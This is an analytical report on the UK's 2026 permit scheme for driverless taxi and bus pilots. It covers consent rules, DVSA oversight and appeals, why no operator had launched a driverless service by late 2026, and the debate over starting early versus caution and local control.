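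The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew the regulations to the special attention of the House of Lords. It was published on 22 May, a week after the regulations came into force and the day applications opened. The committee flagged only one other measure in the report, on student support, and covered nine more in shorter information paragraphs. It flags measures that are politically or legally important as well as ones it thinks ministers have explained or prepared badly, so the flag alone is not evidence that peers objected to the permits. The flag did not affect the regulations' legal force. The report's contents list correspondence with the Home Office about immigration fees, but none with the Department for Transport.

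### Two invented applications

A hypothetical company, Kestrel, wants to run 20 driverless cars in outer London and in Northmere, a made-up district just over the boundary. It needs consent from both TfL and Northmere council. DVSA sends the two requests on Monday 11 January 2027. Because that day counts, the six weeks end on Sunday 21 February.

TfL consents on 12 February. If Northmere refuses on 19 February and gives its reasons in writing, the whole application fails, including the London part. Kestrel could apply again for London alone, but it would need TfL's consent to the new application. If Northmere refuses on 19 February but doesn't send its reasons until Monday 22 February, the reasons are a day late and the council legally counts as having consented.

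Suppose that Northmere never replies. DVSA now has both consents, completes its checks and on 1 April 2027 grants a 15-month permit that expires on 1 July 2028. Kestrel can apply for renewal between 1 January and 1 May 2028, and does so on 1 March. If DVSA is still considering the application in July, the cars can keep running under the old permit, in theory until the end of March 2032. If Kestrel had waited until 15 May to apply, the service would have had to stop on 1 July unless DVSA had renewed the permit by then. If the government keeps to its timetable, the rest of the Act will be in force by that summer, and Kestrel will need the new authorisation and operator's licence as well.

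Kestrel could reduce its risk by applying for London first and asking to add Northmere later. Adding Northmere would be a variation of the permit. TfL would have to consent again, because the original permit depended on its consent, and Northmere would have to agree to the cars entering its area. If either refused, Kestrel could not extend the service but could keep running it in London. The UK government does not expect any cross-boundary services during the pilot, and companies have good reason to avoid them because either authority can refuse.

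Suppose a 12-seat driverless shuttle carries people between a railway station and a hospital, for separate fares, in an English town without franchised buses. No local body has to consent, so the six-week period and deemed consent don't apply. DVSA consults the highway authority and the emergency services if it expects the shuttle to affect them substantially, then makes the decision itself. If the council complains that the shuttle will take passengers from a bus route it subsidises, DVSA can still grant the permit.

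The shuttle company faces some expectations that Kestrel does not. It should supply a draft timetable and join local arrangements such as shared ticketing, unless it can give robust reasons for staying out of them. It will also have to publish its routes, fares and live vehicle locations through the national Bus Open Data Service. But DVSA sets and enforces these terms. The local licensing authority would gain the power to refuse the permit only if the company replaced its shuttle with four-seat cars that people hired for a single fare.

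### Monitoring, suspension and withdrawal

Once a service is running, DVSA can carry out random audits and inspections and investigate complaints. The permit holder must report serious matters within 24 hours of learning of them. These include collisions, fires, injuries that need medical attention, safeguarding incidents and near misses that could have caused serious harm. It must report less serious matters, such as speeding and parking offences, without unreasonable delay. It must also record the miles its cars drive, including those driven empty.

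These duties are in addition to the reports that the special order requires. Developers asked the government not to make them report the same event twice through different channels. A company that holds both approvals may well have to report a collision twice, since collisions are on both lists.

During the pilot, the police and councils deal with traffic offences in the usual way. A council that catches a driverless taxi in a bus lane can send a penalty charge notice to the registered keeper, and will be able to report the offence to DVSA through an online portal. There are no fines yet for breaking the permit's own conditions, because the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles thought civil penalties might be "overly punitive" for pilots. One consultation respondent argued that a fine would be a more proportionate response to a minor breach than altering the permit. That seems right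 for small offences. Without fines, DVSA can ask the company to promise that the problem will not recur, or take the much heavier step of changing, suspending or withdrawing the permit.

The centre's 2025 paper explains the grounds for doing so in the draft regulations. Lightwood told Parliament that the final version differed only on sharing data with emergency responders, so the explanation still holds. DVSA, acting for the Transport Secretary, can step in without the holder's agreement if:

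- the holder breaks a permit condition or a promise it made to officials;
- a vehicle commits a serious or repeated traffic infraction, or several vehicles commit similar ones;
- the application contained a false statement, even an innocent one, or an expectation that the company has not met;
- circumstances have changed so much that officials would not have granted the permit, for instance because the company is insolvent or its vehicles have lost their listing;
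- officials reasonably believe that a vehicle raises serious safety concerns, seriously or repeatedly disrupts traffic, or unacceptably delays an emergency worker;
- a vehicle is unroadworthy.

The ground about expectations is broad enough that a company could put its permit at risk if it told officials it expected to serve a hospital every evening, then dropped the route as unprofitable. Promises that a council negotiates before it consents therefore carry some force, provided that the company includes them in its application. Officials are more lenient about minor infractions. They would not act because one car had entered a yellow box junction before its exit was clear, but they might if it kept happening.

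DVSA must normally send the permit holder and the consenting authority a notice with its reasons, and consider their replies, before it acts. In an urgent case it can suspend the permit or change it temporarily, then ask for their views. Developers and operators wanted a definition of "urgent", and one developer warned that an immediate restriction could threaten a company's existence. The government did not change its approach. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since nobody can list in advance every way a new kind of vehicle might become dangerous.

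Consenting authorities have no such emergency power. They can send their concerns to DVSA but cannot suspend a permit themselves, and one council pointed out in the consultation that it might need to stop a service at once and be unable to. A company needs their consent again to vary its permit, for example by adding vehicles, and officials expect them to keep a role when short permits come up for renewal.

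Councils may also have trouble publicising what they learn. Section 88 makes it an offence to disclose information obtained under a permit condition unless regulations or another law allow it, so a council could not freely give confidential trip data to a local newspaper. Someone who had the company's consent, or reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful, has a defence. The regulations allow several kinds of release. For example, the Transport Secretary can publish factual information about safety incidents where that is in the public interest, and can publish a report that the company should have published but did not.

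### Challenging DVSA's decisions

An applicant or permit holder can ask DVSA to review a refusal to grant or renew a permit, the conditions it attaches, the area and period it sets, or a suspension or withdrawal. The company has 28 days to ask, starting the day after DVSA sends the decision. If DVSA sent Kestrel a refusal on 10 March 2027, Kestrel would have until 7 April. DVSA must acknowledge the request within 14 days and say when it expects to finish, but there is no fixed deadline for the review. A company that applied for renewal on time can keep operating during the review, up to the five-year limit.

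Only companies can use this procedure, so a council cannot ask DVSA to reconsider a condition it thinks is too weak. DVSA also cannot review a council's refusal of consent.

There is no appeal to a tribunal. Several respondents objected, and one developer noted that the Law Commissions had recommended independent appeals. A private hire operator said appeals to a magistrates' court had worked well for the taxi and private hire trade for decades. The Department for Transport considered internal review proportionate for early deployments and said it would reconsider using experience from the pilots. The objectors have the better case where a suspension could close a business, because the same agency would impose the suspension, judge the company's challenge and decide how long the review takes.

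## What operators have done since applications opened

Nearly five months after applications opened, none of the companies preparing robotaxi services in London had formally applied for a passenger permit. Wright (2026) reported this on 15 October 2026 in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, and listed three prospective operators: Wayve, in partnership with Uber; Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; and the ride-booking platform Freenow, owned by the American company Lyft, which is working with the Chinese technology company Baidu. By then Wayve and Uber had been carrying paying passengers for six weeks, but with a licensed driver in every car.

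### Permits, special orders and listings

Other reports agree with Wright's. Popa wrote on 4 September that nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) described Uber and Wayve's rides as still supervised. No report of an application had been found by 5 December 2026. Companies can apply without announcing it, so one may have applied in November. A permit would be harder to miss, because TfL would have had to consent and taxis would have started picking up passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

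Wright's statement is only about passenger permits in London. It does not establish whether a company elsewhere in Britain has applied, or whether a freight company has sought a special order.

There is less public evidence on vehicle approvals. The official list of self-driving vehicles was still empty in June 2026, eight years after Parliament created it. No first entry had been reported by early December, which suggests that the list was still empty, since ministers and the successful company would want to publicise one. Special orders are harder to interpret because the VCA also issues them for trials, so a test car in London could hold one and be no closer to carrying passengers without a driver.

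A driverless launch in 2026 is very unlikely because of the time approval takes. If DVSA had asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL would have had until 15 January 2027 to answer. TfL could have replied sooner, but the agencies would also have had to finish auditing the company, testing the car and visiting the depot. Ministers had hoped for driverless rides in 2026, but the rides offered that year all had a driver.

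### How Wayve and Uber started without a permit

Uber and Wayve became partners in 2024, when Uber also invested in Wayve (Sandle, 2026, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*). To carry paying passengers in London, they used the licensing system that already covers every other Uber in the city.

Under that system, the same authority must license the operator, the driver and the vehicle, a rule that Autonomous Vehicle International calls the "triple-lock". Uber already had an operator's licence from TfL, and the people at the wheel hold ordinary TfL private hire drivers' licences. The cars, electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with Wayve's software, cameras and radar, still had to pass an inspection against TfL's policy and safety standards.

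TfL had approved a supervised robocab service in London by early August. On 5 August Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee, said in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) that the approval covered a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles. She was not surprised, since the companies had been clear that they would begin with a licensed driver at the wheel. Highways Magazine reported that TfL had granted the licences on condition that a driver was present.

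TfL had sounded less accommodating in the spring. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported on 29 April that TfL had warned that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards. The difficulty may have been the equipment that developers add to ordinary cars. On 28 September, TfL said it had cleared the vehicle modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, EconoTimes reported. Russell had cited the same limit in August, so the September statement did not mean the fleet was growing.

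TfL could set terms for this service because Uber charges for the rides. It cannot do this for companies that only test their cars, so Waymo could put far more cars on London's streets than Wayve and Uber, as long as it did not charge for rides.

Popa explains that the driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is doing all the driving. If the car exceeded the speed limit, the driver would be responsible. A driver who doesn't touch the wheel or pedals for an hour is in the same legal position as any other Uber driver. The department's code of practice for trials also applies, so each journey is both a private hire trip and a trial.

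Press reports differ on the size of the fleet. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) gave 15, and Sandle wrote that there would be fewer than 20. Most likely, 12 cars were in service at first and some reporters gave the number TfL had allowed. The service was tiny on any of these counts. Kersley compared the 12 Wayve cars with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on the app.

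The one-year term matters more than the size because, if it began in August 2026, it will end in summer 2027, close to when the government plans to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force. Wayve and Uber could run a supervised service for most of the time until then and apply for full authorisation afterwards, without using the pilot scheme.

### What passengers and reporters found

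Customers cannot specifically order a Wayve car, but anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get one at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. Customers can improve their chances by opting in through the app's settings, and Uber said at the launch that more than 140,000 Londoners had done so (Uber, 2026). That is roughly 10,000 people for each car, so most of them will have waited a long time for a ride. The figure shows curiosity about the service, but it doesn't reliably measure how many people would choose a car with no driver, because opting in is free and every Wayve car still has a driver.

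Passengers unlock the doors with the app. Inside, they can start the trip from a screen that works in 64 languages and shows the planned route, according to Wayve (2026). Because a car with a driver hardly needs these features, the companies seem to be using the supervised rides to test the routine passengers would follow alone. Sarfraz Maredia, who heads Uber's autonomous business, gave another purpose when he told Reuters that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government".

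At launch, Wayve's cars could go anywhere in London except the airports, a much larger area than a first driverless service would probably cover. Because a driver is ready to take over, Wayve can send its cars to streets where the software might struggle. An applicant for the pilot scheme has no driver as backup, so it has a strong reason to start with a few districts.

Olivia Solon of Bloomberg took a ride on a wet morning in the week of the launch. According to Popa, she described autonomous rides in which the driver's hands still hovered over the steering wheel. An Associated Press photograph from 1 September shows a driver in the same pose. Drivers would be expected to do this because of their legal duty, so it is not evidence that the software drives badly. A few press rides also cannot show how often drivers have to take over, which would be the most useful thing to know about the service.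 Most reporters would have a faultless journey in a car that needed help once in 50 trips, but such a car would still be far from ready to drive alone.

Wayve and Uber needed a driver on board only because of the private hire licences they had chosen. CBS News was slightly wrong to report that a supervisor was required because London's regulators did not yet allow full autonomy.

Some of the launch publicity claimed too much. Kersley reports that the first invitations to the companies' party on 3 September promised to celebrate autonomous rides in the city "for the first time" and did not mention a driver. Uber also said that autonomous trips were now available to the British public for the first time, although Scottish bus passengers had been taking them since 2023.

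### Waymo's test fleet

Waymo had more cars on London's streets than any other operator, but none carried paying passengers. The Enfield Dispatch reported in July 2026 that the company was testing 100 cars there. A photograph with Stonham's article shows one of them, a left-hand-drive Jaguar I-Pace, being tested in the City of London in March.

Waymo's plans had been public since the previous autumn. Local Transport Today's *Mayor and TfL now under pressure to shape up their position* (30 October 2025) reported that the journal had asked TfL how it would give Waymo permission to run a pilot, and how it and the Department for Transport would share the decision. A year later, TfL had still not published its criteria.

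In September 2026 Waymo published "Vision for London", in which, Wright notes, it declared itself "ready to work with London to earn its consent". The wording suggests that Waymo thinks it has to negotiate to win TfL's agreement. It has good reason to think so, because by law TfL must accept or refuse an application as it stands.

Unlike Wayve, Waymo already runs taxis without drivers in the United States. Robotaxis there provide hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, according to Highways Magazine. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the London launch was the first time the public had been introduced to his company's system. A supervised service therefore gives Wayve its first experience with paying customers. Waymo already has plenty, so it would gain less from putting private hire drivers in its London cars.

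### Freenow and Baidu in Brent

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi business, began testing with Freenow in the north-west London borough of Brent on 28 July 2026. EconoTimes reports that the cars have safety operators on board and that the companies expect to offer public rides in 2027. The companies have not said whether those rides will be driverless. On 22 October they demonstrated the RT6, one of Apollo Go's vehicles, in London.

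The vagueness about drivers leaves Freenow and Baidu with several options. Like Wayve and Uber, they could get private hire licences for a handful of cars and start with a person at the wheel. They could also apply for a pilot permit or wait for the full Act. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London’s robocabs?*, a taxi trade report from July, forecast wider commercial deployment from 2027, after more trials in 2026. On that timetable, the pilot scheme could be nearly over before Freenow and Baidu are ready to use it.

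News coverage has mostly treated the companies' efforts as a race. The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) described Wayve and Uber hurrying in June to beat Waymo, with Baidu also on its way. They are competing for one of the world's biggest ride-hailing markets, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). Wayve and Uber were the first to sell a ride, but no company had publicly entered the race to run a taxi without a driver.

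### Buses

The scheme is also open to bus-like services, and Britain has more experience of self-driving buses than of self-driving taxis. According to a TfL paper on its approach to automated vehicles, the world's first full-sized self-driving bus service launched in Scotland in 2023. Stagecoach ran the service, called CAVForth, from a park-and-ride site at Ferrytoll in Fife, over the Forth Road Bridge, to Edinburgh Park station. Each bus had a safety driver at the wheel and a second member of staff to look after the passengers. The project's backers had planned for about 10,000 passenger journeys a week, but too few people used the service and Stagecoach ended it in February 2025.

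Publicly funded projects in Sunderland and Cambridge also relied on safety drivers. The Sunderland shuttle was meant to link the city's main transport interchange with its hospital and a university campus. The Cambridge project was meant to connect park-and-ride passengers with university sites west of the city.

CAVForth failed commercially. Its software could drive a full-sized bus across a major bridge under supervision, but passengers choose a bus for its route, frequency and fare, and care little who or what is steering. The service also had two members of staff on board, so it could not save on wages, the main financial attraction of a driverless bus. The pilot scheme would let an operator remove the driver, but that would not attract more passengers.

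By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any bus operator had applied. The scheme is easier for buses than for taxis in one respect, because in most English towns no local body can refuse a driverless bus its permit. The apparent lack of bus applications suggests that something besides local vetoes is holding companies back.

The idea of self-driving buses has more support than the business case for them. On 3 December the London Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL to study how public transport could lead in using the technology (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

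### Why no driverless service had started

The government caused part of the delay. It opened applications so late in May that, to meet the ministers' target of spring 2026, a company would have had to complete the safety assessment, the site visits and TfL's decision within days. The target was therefore out of reach before TfL had received an application.

The first explanation to reach the national press blamed TfL. Kersley reports that anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* the government had missed its targets because TfL refused to produce the guidelines that companies needed. Readers cannot tell whether these sources worked for a company or a ministry with an interest in blaming TfL. Sandle, writing for Reuters on the day of the launch, also listed delays at TfL among the remaining barriers to driverless services, but named no source.

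The London Assembly Transport Committee confirmed in October that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but had given no date for it. Wright says TfL was drafting the guidance at the time, and suggests it might cover the number of cars and where they may operate.

It is less clear how much the wait for guidance delayed companies. The law does not require them to wait for it. A company could have applied in May and let the VCA begin its assessment while TfL was still deciding. Once DVSA asked for consent, TfL would have had to decide within six weeks.

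Still, a sensible company might prefer to wait. TfL could refuse consent after the company had paid for all that work, and the Act sets no criteria for the decision. The Department for Transport gave only a general description in its letter to the committee on 23 June. As the London Assembly quotes the letter, TfL and the boroughs are to "consider local impacts and suitability". A company could not work out from that whether TfL would accept 20 cars or 200, or keep them out of the West End, so it would be spending heavily on a safety case without knowing what terms TfL would set. In August, Russell said her committee would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage, because of questions about safeguarding passengers. The committee has no power over the decision, but TfL could hardly ignore its view.

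TfL has some excuse for being slow. It says in its own paper that it is still unclear which vehicle designs and types of service will appeal to manufacturers and operators, so it has to write criteria for services that do not exist yet. But it had known about Waymo's plans for a year.

Kersley thinks the account that blames TfL's guidelines is too simple. After two weeks of talking to current and former TfL insiders, the companies and researchers, he points to a mixture of infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology, and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party. His reporting covers more than the earlier briefings because he spoke to people on several sides. But insiders who describe a feud in their own organisation have usually taken a side in it, and outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out infighting as a cause. Infighting is also consistent with the complaint about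 guidance, since a divided organisation would be slow to publish a policy.

The limits of the technology deserve more attention than they have had. Popa argues that Wayve's cars have drivers for a legal reason, not a technical one. This is correct about the private hire rules, but it does not explain why the companies chose those rules when another route was open, possibly because Wayve could not yet have convinced the VCA that its software was safe alone. Wayve's system learns from experience and does not use detailed maps or hand-written driving rules. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks as cities like San Francisco. He was describing an achievement, but the same figures are a good reason to keep a driver in the car. The Transport Committee also heard evidence of autonomous vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres.

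This explanation works less well for Waymo, whose American service shows that its cars can manage without drivers on some city streets. Waymo would still have to prove that they can do so in London, where traffic drives on the left, and it has 100 test cars there to collect the evidence it lacks.

A change of government may also have slowed progress. Keir Starmer's ministers were keen on robotaxis, but Wright, citing another *Financial Times* report, writes that Andy Burnham's team "seems to have been uneasy" about the pace of the rollout. In public, the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, welcomed the Wayve and Uber launch in September as "a major milestone", but that service had drivers, and she could have welcomed it while still wanting to go slowly on removing them. Ministers could slow the rollout without announcing a change of policy, because special orders are at the Transport Secretary's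 discretion. Companies would probably have held back if officials had hinted privately that an application would be unwelcome, but there is no public evidence that officials did so.

The timetable gives companies another reason to wait. A company that applied at the end of 2026 might get its permit the following spring, run a small service for a few months, and then have to seek approval again under the full Act. Going first would bring publicity and useful evidence, but the company would have to pay for two rounds of approval in quick succession, and the first becomes less valuable with each month of delay.

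These causes probably reinforced one another, but TfL's missing guidance could explain only the lack of applications in London. No company is known to have applied to run driverless taxis in Manchester or Birmingham either, or a driverless bus in a town where no local body could refuse. Companies may want to start in the biggest market, but if they were ready to run cars without drivers and TfL was the only obstacle, at least one might have been expected to apply elsewhere.

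## The case for starting now

The rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to come into force in the second half of 2027, and ministers could have waited until then. The Department for Transport, the developers and the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the motor industry's trade body, want driverless services to begin sooner. They argue that officials need evidence from British streets to write good rules for 2027, and that small pilots can provide that evidence at low risk because a company needs several approvals before it carries anyone. They also say that waiting would mean avoidable injuries, less independence for people who cannot drive, and lost investment.

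### Evidence from British streets

Waymo was already providing more than 500,000 rides a week in eleven American metropolitan areas in May 2026, according to its statement in the UK government's launch announcement. Some respondents to the Department for Transport's consultation doubted that the technology could cope with London's roads, which differ from American ones. This doubt is a reason for caution, but it also supports running a pilot, because more driving in America would not resolve it.

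Supervised trials in Britain show only how the software drives, because the person at the wheel deals with everything else, such as a passenger who leaves a door open or a police officer waving traffic away from a burst water main. Officials can't see how well a company handles such problems remotely until there is no driver to step in.

Some of the lessons would be commercial or administrative. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services* (2025), the web page that opened the consultation, states that one aim is to learn which commercial models are viable. Officials have also chosen not to prescribe how companies mark their pilot vehicles, because they expect to learn more by seeing different approaches.

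### Keeping the risk small

Government agencies have to approve each pilot, so supporters are not asking the public to trust the software on the developer's word. Siddartha Khastgir heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick. In *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), he welcomed the plan to start with short permits and lengthen them as confidence grows, and was encouraged by the powers to change, suspend or withdraw a permit on safety grounds.

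The VCA and DVSA approvals are not fully independent, because both agencies rely heavily on documents from the company. If the company misunderstands its own system, both agencies could miss the mistake. A pilot's small size is probably better protection, since 20 cars can do far less harm than 2,000 before DVSA stops them. But the department's guidance sets no maximum fleet size, so officials would have to keep each pilot small through its conditions.

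Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. A legal respondent to the consultation thought pilots could be an excellent way to get people used to the technology, but warned that weak safety provisions could cause a public backlash. A bad crash in the first month could delay the industry by more time than it gained by starting early.

### What waiting would cost

Autonomous Vehicle International reported an SMMT forecast that self-driving technology could save 3,900 lives and prevent 60,000 serious accidents over 15 years. Most of the benefit would come late in that period, when many more vehicles would be driving themselves. A few dozen taxis would prevent hardly any deaths, so the forecast's average of 260 lives saved a year is a poor estimate of the lives that would be lost by delaying the pilots a year.

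The number of lives an early start would save therefore depends on whether the pilots speed up the wider rollout. Starting a year early could save more than 260 lives if it brought the whole rollout forward by a year, because the country would have an extra year of widespread use. If it only let some Londoners try a robotaxi sooner, the number would be close to zero. Supporters assume something like the first case but have not shown that a small pilot would speed up the wider rollout. The forecast also assumes that the vehicles will be safer than human drivers.

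Ministers make a similar argument about access. Lightwood told Parliament that the services could widen travel choices for disabled and older people, and the department also hopes to reach places with little public transport. But the first pilots will probably be in cities, where people without a car already have the most alternatives, so bringing the pilots forward would do little for a village with two buses a day unless a rural service also started sooner.

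Lightwood argues that companies will invest in Britain if they have "regulatory confidence". Mike Hawes, SMMT's chief executive, said in the launch announcement that bringing the legislation forward had made Britain a leading European market. Wayve, Uber and Waymo also welcomed the scheme in the announcement, though all three stand to profit from it.

The timing of companies' investments gives mixed support to the argument that the promise of early pilots attracted them. Waymo brought its test cars to London after ministers made that promise, but Uber invested in Wayve in 2024, before they made it. The prospect of a full legal framework may have mattered more than the chance to start a year early.

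### Why supporters want a national permit

The idea of licensing these services nationally, instead of asking councils to adapt their taxi licences, came from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which consulted on it during the review that led to the 2024 Act. They coined the term "highly automated road passenger services" for journeys in vehicles that could travel empty or with only passengers on board. Taxi and private hire law relies on a licensed driver, but nobody in such a vehicle would be legally responsible for its safety.

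As an example of the problem, Simon Connick, a deputy director at the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, told the London Assembly in June 2026 that the difference between a car club and a private hire firm is no longer clear once cars can drive themselves (Connick, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*). A car club supplies a vehicle for the customer to drive, and a private hire firm supplies a vehicle with a driver. A car that arrives empty and then takes the customer to a destination has features of both. A council would first have to decide which rules applied, then rewrite the parts that assume a driver.

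Connick also explained why TfL gives consent but does not issue the permits. The Law Commissions wanted consistent standards and specialist expertise, which one national agency can provide more easily than hundreds of licensing authorities. A technology industry association told the consultation that a national system would prevent a "patchwork of laws". One local authority also wanted strong national minimum standards, because it thought taxi licensing was inconsistent and had gaps in safety.

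The case for a single safety assessment is strong, because a car's ability to detect a cyclist does not change at a council boundary and few district councils could afford the engineers to test it. The case for a single decision on whether the service should run at all is weaker, because kerb space and demand for taxis vary from place to place. Parliament accepted the first argument and only part of the second. A company that wanted to run driverless taxis throughout England would need just one national permit, but also the consent of every licensing authority. Connick said there were no plans to change these roles, though the department would keep them under review as services grow.

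### The options ministers considered

The department submitted its assessment of the options on 19 May 2025 to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the quality of the evidence behind proposed regulations. Ministers publicly committed themselves to an early start when they announced the pilots on 10 June, before the committee gave its opinion on 26 June.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) lists the department's six objectives: to give companies clarity, make deployment possible, fit in with existing licensing, support new approaches, learn from pilots and improve public understanding. Officials began with seven options and rejected five, but kept one of the five, doing nothing, as a baseline.

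Another rejected option was to encourage companies to make more use of existing licences, with an updated code of practice but no new law. Officials concluded that it would meet only one objective, fitting in with existing licensing. Wayve and Uber later took much the same approach with their supervised London service, which allowed them to start selling rides but still required a driver in the car.

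Both options left on the shortlist were new permit schemes. One would put all the detail in regulations. The other, which ministers chose, has brief regulations and leaves most of the detail to guidance. Officials preferred it mainly because they could introduce it sooner. The committee questioned whether so much flexibility would give companies the clarity the department had promised.

However, more detailed regulations would not have helped companies learn what TfL would accept. The Department for Transport says the 2024 Act does not let the government set the grounds on which an authority may give or refuse consent.

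The department also argued that without a scheme, a company acting in bad faith might run a driverless service with no licence. This is one of its weaker arguments, because such a company would already be breaking the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended, and a new permit would not stop a company willing to ignore the law.

The committee rated the assessment fit for purpose but found several gaps. Officials had said little about why they dropped some options, or about how the lack of a scheme harmed passengers as well as companies. The officials expected no adverse effects on particular groups or places, but the committee told them to reconsider because early services would favour cities.

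The costs officials could price, such as the time companies spend learning the rules, exceeded the priced benefits by £2.1 million. The direct cost to business was about £0.1 million a year over ten years. These are small sums for a national scheme, and the department expected better services and innovation to be worth more. But it did not price those benefits, so its assessment does not show how large they are or what would be lost by waiting until late 2027.

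The Regulatory Policy Committee's rating applies to the quality of the evidence and analysis, not to the policy. The department produced a further impact assessment, dated 16 April 2026, after the consultation. The committee notes that the government's rules did not require the department to send it back for another independent check.

### What the consultation showed

Most respondents accepted the department's plans for controlling the pilots, but they were less happy about free applications.

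| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter permits at first | 86 | 39 | 12 |
| The proposed approach to suspending permits | 93 | 10 | 18 |
| In urgent cases, act first and hear the company afterwards | 102 | 11 | 12 |
| No application fee for now | 51 | 58 | 18 |
| A fee after the full Act is in force | 75 | 25 | 22 |

Ministers went ahead with free applications even though more respondents opposed the idea than supported it. A taxi and private hire trade journal objected that multinational companies would pay nothing while competing with drivers and firms that must pay for their licences. But an accessibility organisation feared that fees would put off small providers with good ideas for disabled passengers.

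Developers and councils both generally favoured short permits during the pilots, which suggests that officials had not simply imposed the plan for a cautious start on the industry. But the large majorities do not show support for starting before 2027, because these questions were about how to run the scheme. Someone who thought the whole idea reckless could still want DVSA to be able to suspend a permit.

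### What the department will collect and publish

Companies must report incidents and mileage, and the Department for Transport may also ask for information on how pilots affect traffic and the economy, how well they serve disabled people, what safeguarding problems arise and how they fit with local transport. It also expects companies to take part in interviews or surveys, which an outside organisation may run.

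Each company will have to sign an agreement on sharing data that does not identify individuals, and could lose its special order if it breaks the agreement. The department may share the data with councils, researchers and the public, but it has not promised regular public reports. Supporters who say the pilots will build public trust should want the department to publish such reports.

Khastgir warned that without a standard framework for what data to record and in what format, operators would produce inconsistent evidence. For example, one company might count every message from its control room as remote help, while another might count only the times a car got stuck. Their figures would look comparable but would measure different things. The department's guidance mentions an "agreed standard format" for data sent to DVSA but does not set one out.

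Officials also need better ways to interpret the data. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *Autonomous vehicle PHD research* (2026), a contract notice from January, reports a lack of robust methods for evaluating how automated vehicles behave, especially in the rare situations that pose the greatest danger. The agency was commissioning doctoral research to help fill this gap. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so the full results are unlikely before the rest of the Act is due.

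The Department for Transport's *Evaluation Programme 2026* (2026), published in May, also leaves the pilots off its list of main evaluations. The list includes an older programme that funded self-driving projects, with a report due in 2027. The omission is odd because the department says it gives particular attention to novel policies. Officials have still promised the Regulatory Policy Committee a review of the pilots before the full Act takes effect and another every year after that.

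### Whether the lessons can arrive in time

When ministers opened applications in May 2026, they said lessons from the pilots would support the regulations they were developing. Their call for evidence on those regulations had closed in March, and comments on the draft safety principles closed in September. One set of rules under the Act, on how companies may market their vehicles, was before Parliament by 7 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). No driverless passenger service was known to have started by early December.

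The permit regulations are a rough guide to how long the remaining rules might take. They came into force almost ten months after consultation began on 21 July 2025. If the remaining rules took as long, ministers would have to start consulting by early March 2027 to have them in force by the end of that year. To have them in force at the start of July 2027, ministers would have had to start in early September 2026.

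If a driverless service opened in April 2027, officials on the slower timetable would receive its first monthly figures after they had drafted the rules and begun consulting on them. They could still correct a detail, such as what a company must tell the fire service, but they could hardly redesign the safety system around a few months of driving by a few cars, because they would learn almost nothing from it about the rate of serious crashes.

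Lessons about the approval process could come sooner, but only if companies apply. The VCA would learn a good deal from its first full safety assessment, even if it rejected the application, and the DVSA would find out how long its checks take and what they cost.

The argument that pilots help improve the rules is stronger over a longer period. Officials can revise guidance at any time, and ministers can amend regulations after 2027, so evidence from services running in 2027 and 2028 could improve the rules even if it came too late to shape the first version. This is still a good reason to run pilots, but starting before the full Act takes effect becomes less urgent, because services authorised under the Act would produce much of the same evidence.

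Temporary arrangements could also drag on. A private hire operator told the consultation that micromobility, which includes rental e-scooters, had remained permanently on trial, and that this had restricted opportunities for new companies. The department's evaluation programme for 2026 still includes a second evaluation of the e-scooter trials. If the full Act slips beyond 2027, the self-driving pilots would have more time to produce evidence, but companies would be operating under short permits for longer than planned.

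Officials have promised a review before the full Act takes effect. It will look mainly at how many organisations have used the scheme and on what scale. The Regulatory Policy Committee also wanted evidence on passengers' safety and satisfaction from sources other than the operators. Officials plan to question companies that did not use the scheme, too. Unless a driverless service starts soon, those interviews may be the most useful, since Wayve and Uber could explain why they chose to keep a driver in the car.

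## The case for caution and for local control

The London Assembly Transport Committee made the fullest public case for holding back in its October 2026 report. The committee questions the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, who is responsible for TfL, and makes recommendations to him and the government. Wright reported that its members had "not currently heard sufficient evidence" to persuade them that London should welcome driverless passenger services. They also argued that ministers should hand TfL the power to license these services.

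The arguments for caution and for local control often appear together, but neither depends on the other. Someone could look forward to robotaxis and still want TfL to license them, or think London has no use for them and be happy for a national agency to turn them down.

### How the committee gathered its evidence

The committee set out to learn whether and how companies could get licences for these services in London, and what part the Mayor and TfL should play. Highways News' *London Assembly investigating aims and objectives of autonomous passenger vehicle trials* (2026) adds that members wanted to know about drivers' jobs, other road users and the Mayor's Transport Strategy. That strategy includes Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets by 2041.

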